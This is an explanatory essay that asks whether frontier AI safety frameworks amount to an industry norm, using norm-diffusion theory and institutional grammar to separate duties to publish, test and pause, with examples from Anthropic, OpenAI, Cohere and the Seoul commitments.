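# What the Norm of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Requires

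## Frontier safety frameworks and the idea of a norm

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will look for severe risks in its most capable AI models and what it will do to limit them. These companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by an international team of experts, most frameworks concentrate on a few dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and highly autonomous AI systems.

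People who follow AI policy often describe these frameworks as a norm that is spreading through the industry. Whether they are right depends on what the norm requires: a document, a test for dangerous capabilities, or a halt when protections are inadequate. All three were part of the idea from the start. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, asked developers to state five things: which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections they would then need, which tests would give early warning, what they would do if protections lagged behind (including whether they were prepared to pause), and how outsiders could tell whether they had kept their commitments.

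METR expected the idea to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. Someone who thought dangerous models were imminent would expect the tests to lead to a halt soon, while a sceptic would expect to have to do some testing and little else.

### An if-then commitment, step by step

Most frameworks work through if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model reaches this threshold, we will have these safeguards in place". A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the risk from a model. The fullest worked example is in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. The model below, Heron, is invented, but its developer's commitment is based on the one in Karnofsky's example.

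The developer sets its capability threshold before Heron exists. The threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggests specifying that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that the model's help would give them a better than 10 percent chance of success.

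Nobody can test for that directly, because the test would require people to make weapons. Researchers can run laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins, but these are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use tests that are strictly easier than the real task, such as questions on biology and chemistry. If Heron does badly on questions that a competent adviser would find easy, it is unlikely to be a competent adviser, and the developer can carry on. A good score doesn't show that Heron is dangerous, but it removes the developer's best reason for thinking the model safe. Testers also have to try hard to get good answers from Heron, since bad prompting can make a model look weak. A careful developer leaves a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

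Suppose Heron does well. The developer must then adopt two safeguards. It may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and it must store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it and undo its training to refuse. An outside team spends some weeks trying to trick Heron into helping and fails. But the security reviewers conclude that a capable criminal group could steal the weights.

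The condition in the "if" has been met, but the developer has only half of the protections the "then" requires. Under Karnofsky's version, the developer should not deploy Heron, or even store it, until it can protect the weights. It should probably also have paused further development once the warning signs appeared. A pause clause is wording that commits a developer to stop training or releasing a model in this situation. The earlier steps took money and staff time, but a pause could lose the developer its place in the market for as long as the security work takes.

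In practice, both the test results and the decisions based on them have been less clear-cut. Reviewing the lessons of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In these cases, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

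Both Karnofsky and METR allowed for an escape clause, under which a developer may continue if less careful rivals are racing ahead. METR added the condition that a developer using the clause should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe.

### From the first policies to the changes of 2026

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In May 2024, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks, and four more joined the pledge later. By December 2025, twelve developers, including the first three, had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Lawmakers had also begun to make the practice a legal requirement by then, notably in the European Union, California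 and New York.

Then the frameworks' texts and the companies' conduct began to diverge. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version and, according to Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, "dropped its pause commitment". It had revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the highest cyber threshold in its framework. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold.

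### What a norm is and how one spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the standard account of how norms spread, defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" is important because a norm exists where people share the view that actors of a certain kind ought to do something, and disapprove when one of them doesn't. Frontier developers tend to buy their chips from the same few suppliers, but this is a regularity rather than a norm, because nobody would think a developer had done wrong by finding another supplier.

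You can't observe such a view directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications that people offer. In their example, the United States kept using land mines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. They deliberately keep the existence of a norm separate from conduct, because otherwise nobody could ask whether norms change conduct. So neither a breach nor conforming behaviour proves whether a norm exists. Anthropic's long public explanation of its February 2026 changes is similar evidence that at least somebody expected the company to pause. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's competitors shared that expectation.

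Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt the norm, usually through an organisation. Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker behind the Red Cross, had to convince military commanders that captured medics were not spoils of war. If the entrepreneurs win over enough actors, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. More actors then adopt the norm rapidly, partly because others have. They want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of, and earlier adopters praise or shame them. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm so much for granted that they stop discussing it. For example, few people now debate whether women should vote.

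Women's suffrage also gives a sense of how fast norms spread. Campaigners took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to persuade twenty states to adopt it. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative rules for locating a norm's tipping point. Tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and it matters which states these are. Some are critical, meaning the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain made land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 counted for more than that of a country that had never made or used any. But Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict it, and they stress that many norms never reach a tipping point.

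### When the actors are a few competing firms

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states, though they mention that campaigners sometimes target companies directly, as they did over McDonald's foam sandwich boxes. Applying the theory to frontier developers strains it in several places, most obviously because there are so few of them. A third of all states is a large group, but if the relevant population is the twenty companies that have now signed the Seoul pledge, a third is about seven. If it is Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a third is one company, and the norm tipped on the day Anthropic published its policy, which can't be right. With numbers this small, the share of adopters means little, so applying the theory depends mostly on deciding which developers are critical.

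Which developers are critical to a norm depends on what the norm requires. If one developer refuses to publish a framework, the other frameworks are about as useful as before. But nearly every serious rival is critical to a norm of pausing, because a developer near the frontier that refuses to pause may take the lead and can undo much of the good that the others do by pausing.

With competition, a developer that complies by stopping also loses something when its rivals carry on, whereas a country that gave women the vote lost nothing when its neighbour declined to. METR warned in 2023 that cautious companies might slow down while incautious ones rushed forward. Anthropic later gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy, arguing in the third version that if one developer paused while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace".

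*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses evolutionary game theory to study how firms racing to develop AI might escape the trap. This kind of theory models how strategies spread through a population when the successful ones get copied. In the model, voluntary commitments lead to good outcomes for society when peers or an institution punish those who break them. That is a large condition, because the commitments in the model are binding agreements, whereas a developer can rewrite its own voluntary framework whenever it likes.

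Motives are also harder to read in firms than in states. A state may adopt a norm to look legitimate to its own citizens. A developer's audience is presumably some mixture of customers, employees, investors and regulators, and it may publish a framework to please any of them. Wetterberg, in research on the global clothing industry, proposed that self-regulation has taken root in an industry if firms that labour campaigners never targeted have also adopted it. By the same reasoning, a framework from a company that had made no pledge and faced no pressure would be better evidence of a norm than one from a company that had promised it at a summit.

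Finally, the roles overlap, since Anthropic was both an entrepreneur for the norm and one of the firms it would constrain. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and said in its *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Unlike states, all of these companies are also subject to a higher authority, because governments can regulate them. Once a law requires a framework, a developer may publish one simply to comply, so the document is no longer much evidence of what the company thinks it ought to do.

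### Publish, test or pause

The claim that the norm has spread can therefore be true of one requirement and false of another. The norm could require companies to publish a framework, to test models for dangerous capabilities, or to pause when safeguards fall short. A company can publish a framework without doing the other two. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, only nine contained capability thresholds, and without a threshold it is hard to say what a test result should trigger. Anthropic's change of February 2026 reduced the number of pause commitments by one but left the number of published frameworks the same, because Anthropic kept its framework and added new duties to report on risk.

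People disagreed even about what had been lost. In the online discussion under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such commitments to work through government policy, and had generally written about escape clauses as well. Another participant argued that a company that can change its commitment at any time has not committed to pausing at all. On that last reading, there was never a pause requirement that could spread.

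The claim being tested is that frontier developers easily adopted a vague norm of having a safety framework but never adopted its demanding core requirement to stop when safeguards fall short.

The evidence is mixed. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, which suggests that commitments to pause did spread. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra suggests that a framework can still constrain a company as it approaches a threshold. The claim also conflates how precisely a norm specifies what actors should do with how much it changes what they would have done anyway. The duty to publish a document demands little, but it isn't obviously vague, since anyone can check whether the document exists. If developers did balk at pausing, the burden may have deterred them more than the wording.

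## How to state exactly what the norm requires

Judging whether a norm has spread requires knowing what would count as breaking it. "Developers should be responsible about frontier AI" is too vague for this, because any company can point to something responsible it has done. Political scientists have developed tools for stating norms more exactly, some suited to shared beliefs and others to long documents with many promises.

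### Who ought to do what

Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, breaks Finnemore and Sikkink's definition into its parts. She argues that a norm needs a sense of "ought", a defined actor, and a specific action that people expect of that actor. Members of some community must share this expectation, and it must be specific enough for them to identify a violator. Something that lacks one of these parts may be important, but it isn't a norm.

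A norm that loses its "ought" becomes a mere regularity, like developers buying their chips from the same few suppliers. If it doesn't specify an actor, it is a moral principle, such as "nobody should have to live on the streets". A whole society can believe this and still have no one in particular to blame for homelessness. Jurkovich thinks researchers were puzzled that "sustainable development" changed so little because they treated a moral principle as a norm. "AI should be safe" is also a moral principle, since it doesn't say who has to make AI safe.

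It is harder to tell a norm from what philosophers call a supererogatory standard, one that goes beyond duty. People praise those who meet such a standard but don't condemn those who fall short. Jurkovich borrows an example from the philosopher J. O. Urmson, in which a soldier throws himself on a live grenade to save his squad. If he had stayed where he was, nobody could have told him that he ought to have jumped. Giving to charity is a smaller example. People describe duties and generous acts in much the same words ("it was the right thing to do"), so if commentators praise a developer for pausing, they may believe that developers have a duty to pause or that this one did more than duty required.

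A law also differs from a norm because it can exist without any shared belief behind it. Jurkovich remembers that students in her college dormitory streamed films illegally and nobody thought worse of them. Nearly every state has ratified a treaty that recognises a right to food, yet other governments did not shame the United Kingdom when about four million Britons lacked secure access to food. California's law on safety frameworks likewise doesn't show that anyone in the industry would think badly of a company without a framework.

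Carla Winston's *Norm Structure, Diffusion, and Evolution* (2018) adds the reason for the behaviour. It describes a norm as a combination of a problem, a value and a behaviour, in which people who hold the value should respond to the problem with the behaviour. Two companies can therefore behave alike while following different norms. Suppose both publish a framework. The first sees the problem as public ignorance of what AI companies are doing, and it values openness. The second sees the problem as catastrophic misuse and values preventing harm, and it publishes because a public promise is harder to abandon. Their behaviour would look the same until one of their models crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. The first company could then satisfy its norm by telling the public, while the second would have to stop.

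### A grammar for written commitments

A more mechanical method is useful for long documents. In *A Grammar of Institutions*, Crawford and Ostrom break a text into single statements and sort the parts of each into five slots: who the statement applies to; whether they must, must not or may do something; the act or outcome; when and where the statement applies; and the penalty, which they call the "or else". They expanded the method in a chapter of Ostrom (2005).

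In one of their examples, male US citizens over eighteen must register for possible military service by filling out a form at the post office, or else face arrest. Only the fourth slot, "when and where", is blank. A blank there means the statement applies always and everywhere within its scope, and a blank "who" means it applies to every member of the group. A blank "or else" has no such default, and Crawford and Ostrom use it to separate rules from norms. The registration requirement is a rule, but a sign on an office microwave telling users that they must clean up their own mess is a norm, because it comes with no penalty. If the "must" is missing as well, as in "the person who placed the call calls back when the line drops", the statement describes a convenient shared strategy.

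Crawford and Ostrom count a consequence as a penalty only if the group decided on it collectively, another rule or norm allows or requires somebody to impose it, and somebody has the job of watching for violations. Adding the words "or else" is not enough. The penalty doesn't have to come from a government, so a village can have a real rule against letting animals trample its irrigation channels if the villagers have arranged for monitoring and fines. The office worker who leaves soup in the microwave faces no agreed penalty and can only guess how colleagues will react.

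The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) updated the method for people who code policy documents. It added a slot for whoever receives an action, and it separated statements that regulate conduct from statements that define things, such as who holds a position or what a term covers. A definition can matter as much as a duty because it may determine whether the duty applies.

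### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the obvious text to parse because so many developers agreed to the same words. MLex (2025) reported that the four later signatories were Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, has an opening, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. In the opening, the companies promise to develop frontier AI responsibly and to publish a safety framework showing how they have done so. The table covers that promise and the four paragraphs with most of the substance.

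| Act | Who | Must or may | Conditions | Left to the signatory | Or else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks (opening) | Signatories | "undertake" | By the AI summit in France, February 2025 | Form and level of detail | Empty |
| Assess the risks of frontier models (I) | Signatories | "will" | Throughout a model's life, including before release; before and during training "as appropriate" | Which tests to run, and whether to use outside evaluators | Empty |
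| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and check whether a model has breached them (II) | Signatories | "will" | None stated, so always | Where the thresholds lie, and whether a model has reached them | Empty |
| Describe how they will choose and apply safeguards (III) | Signatories | "will" | None stated, so always | Which safeguards, and how strong | Empty |
| Set out processes for models that meet or exceed a threshold (IV) | Signatories | "will" | None stated for writing the processes, which apply once a model's risks reach a threshold | What the processes are, and whether the remaining risk is low enough | Empty |
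| Not develop or deploy the model at all (IV) | Signatories | "commit not to" | If safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Whether this is the case | Empty |

The first slot covers fewer companies than the phrase "industry norm" suggests, because the commitments bind only the twenty that signed them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not sign, so it breaks no promise by ignoring them. Whether it breaks a norm depends on whether people expect every frontier developer to follow them.

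In the second slot, the text never uses "must". It uses "will" for the main acts and "should" for how well the companies perform them. For example, signatories will set thresholds, and these should reflect input from trusted actors. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times. For Ostrom, "should" and "must" both express an obligation, though "should" is weaker in everyday language.

The definitions also limit the duties. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a literal reading, a signatory whose best model trails the leaders has no frontier models, and so nothing to assess under paragraph I. It would arguably still have to publish a document, so on this reading the promise to publish applies to more companies than any of the other promises.

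Most of what the signatories decide for themselves concerns thresholds. In paragraph II they promise to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, but they don't specify who would make that judgment. The law firm Freshfields understood that each company would decide for itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* described "specific agreed-upon thresholds" that the companies would define together with governments and others. The wording supports Freshfields' reading, because companies should seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments, only "as appropriate", and those governments have no veto.

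According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 27 nations also agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. But the companies did not make their own promises depend on the outcome.

A signatory can choose its own thresholds, within some limits. It should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. A company that wrote only "we will stop if things get too dangerous" would fall short on all of these. But a company could meet them all with a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. It could also raise the threshold later, since the opening allows approaches to "evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly.

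The halt in paragraph IV needs the closest reading because there are two versions of it. In the final sentence, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. The developer of Heron, the invented model, had blocked misuse but could not yet protect the weights from criminals. It could probably fix its security with some months of work. On a strict reading, the sentence doesn't apply to this developer, because adequate safeguards are possible even though they aren't in place yet.

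The sentence before that one does cover delays, since it concerns processes for continuing only if the company assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. But the signatories promise to set out processes "they intend to follow", and they make the assessment themselves. In paragraph VI they also promise to adhere to the earlier commitments. A demanding reader can combine paragraphs IV and VI into a duty to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate, but a company that wants a lighter duty can point to the words "cannot" and "intend".

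### What it means to have no penalty

None of these clauses is a rule by Crawford and Ostrom's test, because the signatories agreed on no consequence for a breach, gave nobody the power to impose one, and appointed no monitor. They promise in paragraph VIII to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess whether they adhere to their frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders do. Journalists and campaigners may still criticise a company that breaks a commitment, but the signatories haven't arranged for this.

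A game in Ostrom's book shows how much a norm must achieve when no penalty backs it. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets *c*, and if neither does, each gets *d*. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0, where 1 > *c* > *d* > 0. Here, cooperating represents pausing when safeguards are inadequate. A developer gains 1 − *c* by carrying on if its rival pauses, and *d* if its rival carries on too. So without a norm, both carry on.

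A norm changes the payoffs by adding a reward for obeying it and a penalty for breaking it, which together sum to Δ. A developer whose rival pauses will also pause if Δ is greater than 1 − *c*. If *c* were 0.7, for instance, Δ would have to be more than 0.3. If the rival carries on, Δ has to be greater than *d* for the developer to pause.

Δ has an internal part, such as pride and guilt, and an external part that comes from other people, such as a better or worse reputation. In the version of the game with a monitor, the external part counts only when the monitor is watching and can report who defected. Otherwise the internal part alone has to outweigh the temptation to defect. Crawford and Ostrom add that a small, stable community can live by such a norm for some time, but newcomers who don't share it can quickly undo it.

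California's Senate Bill 53 settles some of the questions that the Seoul signatories left open. In the passage that METR reproduces, a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law replaces "will" with "shall", covers companies that never signed the commitments, and lets the state penalize violations. But it doesn't settle how much danger is too much. Developers still choose their own thresholds, since the law only requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to "defining and assessing" them.

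### The three requirements in the same form

The requirements to publish, test and pause can now go into the same slots. Each row of this table reads across as a sentence.

| Requirement | Who | Must or may | Act | Conditions | Or else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | A frontier developer | must | publish a safety framework and keep it up to date | for as long as it develops frontier models. | None |
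| Test | A frontier developer | must | test each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities | before releasing it. | None |
| Pause | A frontier developer | must | stop training or releasing a model | while the model has reached a capability threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. | None |

These sentences depart from the Seoul wording in a few places. They apply to any frontier developer, because a norm that covered only companies that had promised to follow it would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary expectation that people keep their promises.

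"Test" is narrower than "assess the risks", which is what the signatories agreed to do at Seoul. A company could assess a model's risks by argument alone, for example by reasoning that it is weaker than an older model that caused no harm. In paragraph I, the signatories say that assessments should consider the results of evaluations only "as appropriate". Most signatories later wrote frameworks, though, and testing for dangerous capabilities is a standard part of those frameworks.

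The pause requirement applies while safeguards *are* inadequate, so a developer can't escape it by arguing that better ones are possible. It is worded "training or releasing" because the frameworks differ on which activity to halt. In METR's December 2025 comparison, six of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, while Magic and Nvidia have them only for development. A developer that stops either activity has met at least part of the requirement. Which one it stops matters most when a model is dangerous even inside the company.

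Setting thresholds does not have a separate row because thresholds are part of the conditions for a pause. A company could publish a framework and test every model without setting any thresholds.

The pause row still has a weakness that rewording cannot remove, because somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are inadequate, and at present this is usually the developer. Outsiders can easily check whether a document exists, but they will rarely be able to tell that a company has carried on with inadequate safeguards unless the company admits it or an insider reports it.

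### One norm, a bundle or rival readings

There is a case for treating testing, pausing and publication as a single norm. A developer can't know when to pause unless it tests, and testing for danger has little point if no result would change what it does. Publication lets outsiders check on both. The Seoul commitments support this view, because companies are to publish frameworks to "demonstrate" that they are developing AI responsibly. A company that only published a framework would not be doing what the framework is supposed to demonstrate.

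But the dependence is mostly one-way, because pausing requires testing but a company can test without being willing to pause. Each requirement also addresses a different problem, in Winston's sense. Publishing addresses outsiders' ignorance, and the value behind it is openness. Testing addresses the developer's own ignorance of what its model can do, and the value is care. Pausing addresses a danger that the developer knows about but can't yet control, and the value is preventing harm even when that takes a large sacrifice. Winston calls related combinations of problem, value and behaviour a "norm cluster", which fits better than "norm" in the singular because people can accept one member of a cluster while ignoring another.

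They can also disagree about which members are obligatory, and some of this disagreement was visible on the day of the announcement. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), collected reactions to the commitments. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the international scientific report on AI safety, particularly welcomed the promise to "halt their models where they present extreme risks". Beth Barnes, METR's founder, was excited that so many parties had agreed to set out "red lines". David Zapolsky of Amazon stressed that companies should be transparent about how they manage risks. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was glad of the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, saw a foundation for domestic regulation.

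A few sentences in a press release are weak evidence. Zapolsky may have taken the promise to halt for granted, and companies seldom advertise when they would withdraw a product. Still, the reactions show that a company could warmly welcome the commitments without mentioning the promise to halt, which is the most demanding of them.

In Jurkovich's terms, the disagreement is about whether pausing is a norm or a supererogatory standard. Someone may sincerely believe that developers owe the public a framework and a round of tests, and that a company that also gives up its lead for safety is acting admirably but doing more than it has to. If most of the industry thinks this way, the pause requirement can appear in many documents without being a norm.

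### Which breaches draw blame

Ostrom distinguishes "rules-in-form", which exist on paper but may be unknown to the participants and have no effect on them, from "rules-in-use", which people know and act on. To find out which clauses of the commitments are in use, researchers have to look at how companies behave and how people react. Reading the commitments more carefully won't reveal what the industry thinks, because any text can contain a clause that nobody takes seriously.

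Jurkovich holds that a response to violation is both necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm, while the reasons people give for their behaviour are neither. This conflicts less than it seems to with Finnemore and Sikkink, who look for norms in people's justifications. Jurkovich is worried about people who explain their good deeds, since a donor can explain a gift that nobody required. In Finnemore and Sikkink's land mine example, the United States was explaining why it did not do what others expected. People seldom feel a need to explain why they weren't heroic, so an explanation of this kind suggests a norm. Anthropic was also explaining a departure when it defended its changes of February 2026.

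But "necessary" is too strong, because if everybody keeps a norm, there are no violations to respond to. The duty to pause applies only when a model has reached a threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. A year without blame may mean that nobody cares about the requirement, that no developer has yet been in that position, or that one was and kept quiet about it.

Blame also has to come from the group whose norm is in question. If campaigners condemn a company but its competitors are indifferent, there may be a norm among campaigners and none among developers. Critics may also be blaming a company for something other than the breach the researcher is studying. Those who accused Anthropic of abandoning its commitment in 2026 may have believed that every frontier developer ought to pause when safeguards are inadequate, or only that a company should keep its word. The commenter who recalled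 employees saying that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast was complaining, at least in part, about a broken promise.

A company that never promised to pause would be a better test. If it carried on with inadequate safeguards and other developers condemned it, that would be good evidence of a norm, because they could not be objecting to a broken promise.

### A framework without thresholds

A developer can meet some of the three requirements without meeting all of them. Cohere, a Canadian developer and an original Seoul signatory, has published a framework, but METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting development or deployment. Of the nine elements METR looked for, Cohere's framework has four: security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, accountability, and a policy for updates. The risks it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory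 outcomes and insecure code.

If the norm is to publish a framework, Cohere has complied. If it is to pause, Cohere has not accepted it in writing, because its framework describes no situation in which it would stop. It is harder to tell from the framework whether Cohere meets a requirement to test, since a company can run tests that its framework doesn't mention.

It is less clear whether Cohere has broken the Seoul commitments. In paragraph II the signatories promised to set thresholds, but under the definitions a company may base these on estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors instead of capabilities. This helps Nvidia and Naver, which also lack capability thresholds but have conditions for halting. Cohere could try the same defence, or it could argue that its models aren't frontier AI because they don't match the most advanced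 ones. It had also signalled early on that it read the commitments in its own way. In the UK government's press release, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said he was encouraged by the industry's growing focus on misinformation, data security and bias, while most other frameworks focus on different dangers.

METR, which originally proposed these frameworks, counts Cohere's among the twelve published ones. It notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular domains rather than focusing solely on catastrophe, but it does not accuse either of a breach. This is evidence that a document is enough for a company to count as having a framework, but it is weak because METR was comparing texts rather than assigning blame, and observers may expect less of Cohere because they don't see it as a leading developer. If so, they have placed Cohere outside the "who" slot, and their silence is not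 evidence about whether the companies inside it must set thresholds.

Anthropic's case supports the opposite conclusion. It is plainly a leading developer and kept publishing a framework after February 2026, yet it was criticized for dropping its pause commitment. A norm that only requires publishing a framework can't explain that criticism.

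## How vague, specific and demanding norms spread

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments were precise about the deadline for publishing a framework but vague about the conditions under which they would halt a model. Researchers who study international norms disagree about whether vague wording weakens a norm or helps it spread. Two properties of a norm are relevant to this disagreement, and a norm can have either without the other. Specificity is how exactly the norm states who must do what and when, so that others can recognise a breach. Demandingness is how far the norm requires actors to depart from what they would have done anyway.

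### The case for exact wording

Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that states obey most international rules, even though nobody can force them to, because they regard those rules as legitimate. He called this effect a rule's "compliance pull". One source of legitimacy, he argued, is determinacy, or how clearly the rule states what it requires. A government that wants to evade an unclear rule can usually find a reading that permits what it already planned to do. Other governments may suspect bad faith but will struggle to prove it.

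Franck also saw that very simple rules give silly results in cases their authors didn't foresee. He called such rules "idiot rules" and contrasted them with "sophist rules", which allow for exceptions and so need an interpreter whom people trust. A rule that a developer must halt whenever a model scores above 80 percent on a biology exam would be an idiot rule, since the exam may turn out to be too easy. A rule to halt when risk is unacceptable avoids this problem, but it works only if somebody other than the developer can decide what is unacceptable.

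Research on legalization, which asks how closely an agreement resembles law, considers three properties: precision, obligation (how firmly the agreement binds its parties), and delegation (how much authority outsiders such as courts have to interpret and apply it). A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. A voluntary promise can also be precise. The Seoul commitments score low on obligation and delegation throughout, but their precision varies from clause to clause.

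In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Jeffrey Legro tested whether stronger norms restrain conduct better. He compared three interwar norms, which restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and chemical weapons. He judged the strength of each norm by its specificity, its durability (how long it had lasted and how it had stood up to challenges) and its concordance (how widely states accepted it in treaties and diplomacy). The submarine rules did well on these measures. A protocol signed in London in 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first getting its passengers and crew to safety. Governments had never brought comparable rules for bombing into force.

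The submarine rules collapsed anyway in the Second World War. Within months, German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Yet the main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Legro found that military culture, meaning each service's beliefs about the right way to fight, explained this better. The German navy saw the submarine as a weapon for cutting off trade, whereas the British navy saw it mainly as support for the battle fleet and followed the rules for longer. Neither country's army saw much use for gas in the kind of war it wanted to fight.

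Legro did not conclude that norms are useless, and three norms in one war are too few to show that precision is useless. The submarine rules were exact, but they also differed from the ban on gas in how much they demanded, because they required navies to give up surprise, which is most of what makes a submarine useful.

### Why vague norms find adopters

Actors may adopt a norm because it is vague. Van Kersbergen and Verbeek (2007), in *The politics of international norms*, give two reasons why governments prefer vague norms. Each government can keep its own interpretation, which makes a breach hard to establish, and more governments can sign. Disputes arise later, when somebody tries to apply the norm and the signatories discover what the others thought they had agreed to. Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms spread leaves out these later disputes, since it follows a norm from emergence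 to internalisation as though its content stayed the same.

Van Kersbergen and Verbeek's example is subsidiarity in the European Union, the idea that governments should take decisions at the lowest level that can handle them. By 1991 many national leaders were worried about the European Commission, the body that proposes European laws. Earlier reforms had given it more power than they wanted, and the treaty they were negotiating at Maastricht would add a common currency and more majority voting. The twelve governments could never have agreed on a precise list of which powers belonged to the European Community and which to the member states, so they adopted subsidiarity instead. Outside the areas reserved for it, the Community was to act only where the member states could not achieve a goal well enough themselves and the Community could do better.

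The leaders agreed quickly because each had a different reason to like this. A government that distrusted the Commission could expect to limit its power. The Commission could use the same words to justify acting wherever action at European level would work better. Regional governments could argue that "lowest level" meant them and use this against their national governments.

The struggle over what subsidiarity meant began almost at once. After a summit in Edinburgh in 1992, the Commission had to test existing laws against the new norm. It revised its directives on drinking water and bathing water, and replaced a proposed directive on zoos with a non-binding recommendation. From 1997 it had to attach a "subsidiarity sheet" to each draft law, answering whether the problem crossed borders in ways that member states could not regulate satisfactorily, whether leaving it to them would conflict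 with the treaty, and whether European action would bring clear benefits. In their protocol, the member states still called subsidiarity "a dynamic concept" whose application would vary with circumstances.

National governments continued to gain influence. In the late 1990s they began to coordinate some social and economic policies through recommendations and peer pressure, and they led this work rather than the Commission. A draft constitution in 2003 proposed an early warning system, under which the Commission would have to review a proposal if national parliaments holding a third of the votes objected on grounds of subsidiarity. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, but the Lisbon Treaty brought a version of the system into force in 2009.

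The norm stayed vague while the procedures for applying it became steadily more exact. The governments settled who had to justify a proposal, on what form, and who could object, but never settled in principle whether Europe should regulate zoos. So a vague norm can produce precise rules, though the rules may favour whoever wins the later dispute.

It is less clear how much difference subsidiarity made. Van Kersbergen and Verbeek conclude that it shifted power towards national governments, but also report that most policy areas became more centralised between 1992 and 2001. They infer from the slower flow of new initiatives that subsidiarity still had an effect. That is plausible, but a legislature may also slow down because it has already covered most subjects.

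Van Kersbergen and Verbeek chose to study the European Union because they thought a fight over a norm's meaning was unlikely there. The Union has a dense body of law and a court that could have settled the question. If states fight over a norm even there, they would probably do so more often elsewhere. Safety frameworks have no such court. Van Kersbergen and Verbeek also suspect that these fights are more likely when applying the norm would change the balance of power between the main actors. If they are right, developers are likely to argue much more about pausing, which can make a company lose its lead, than about publishing a document.

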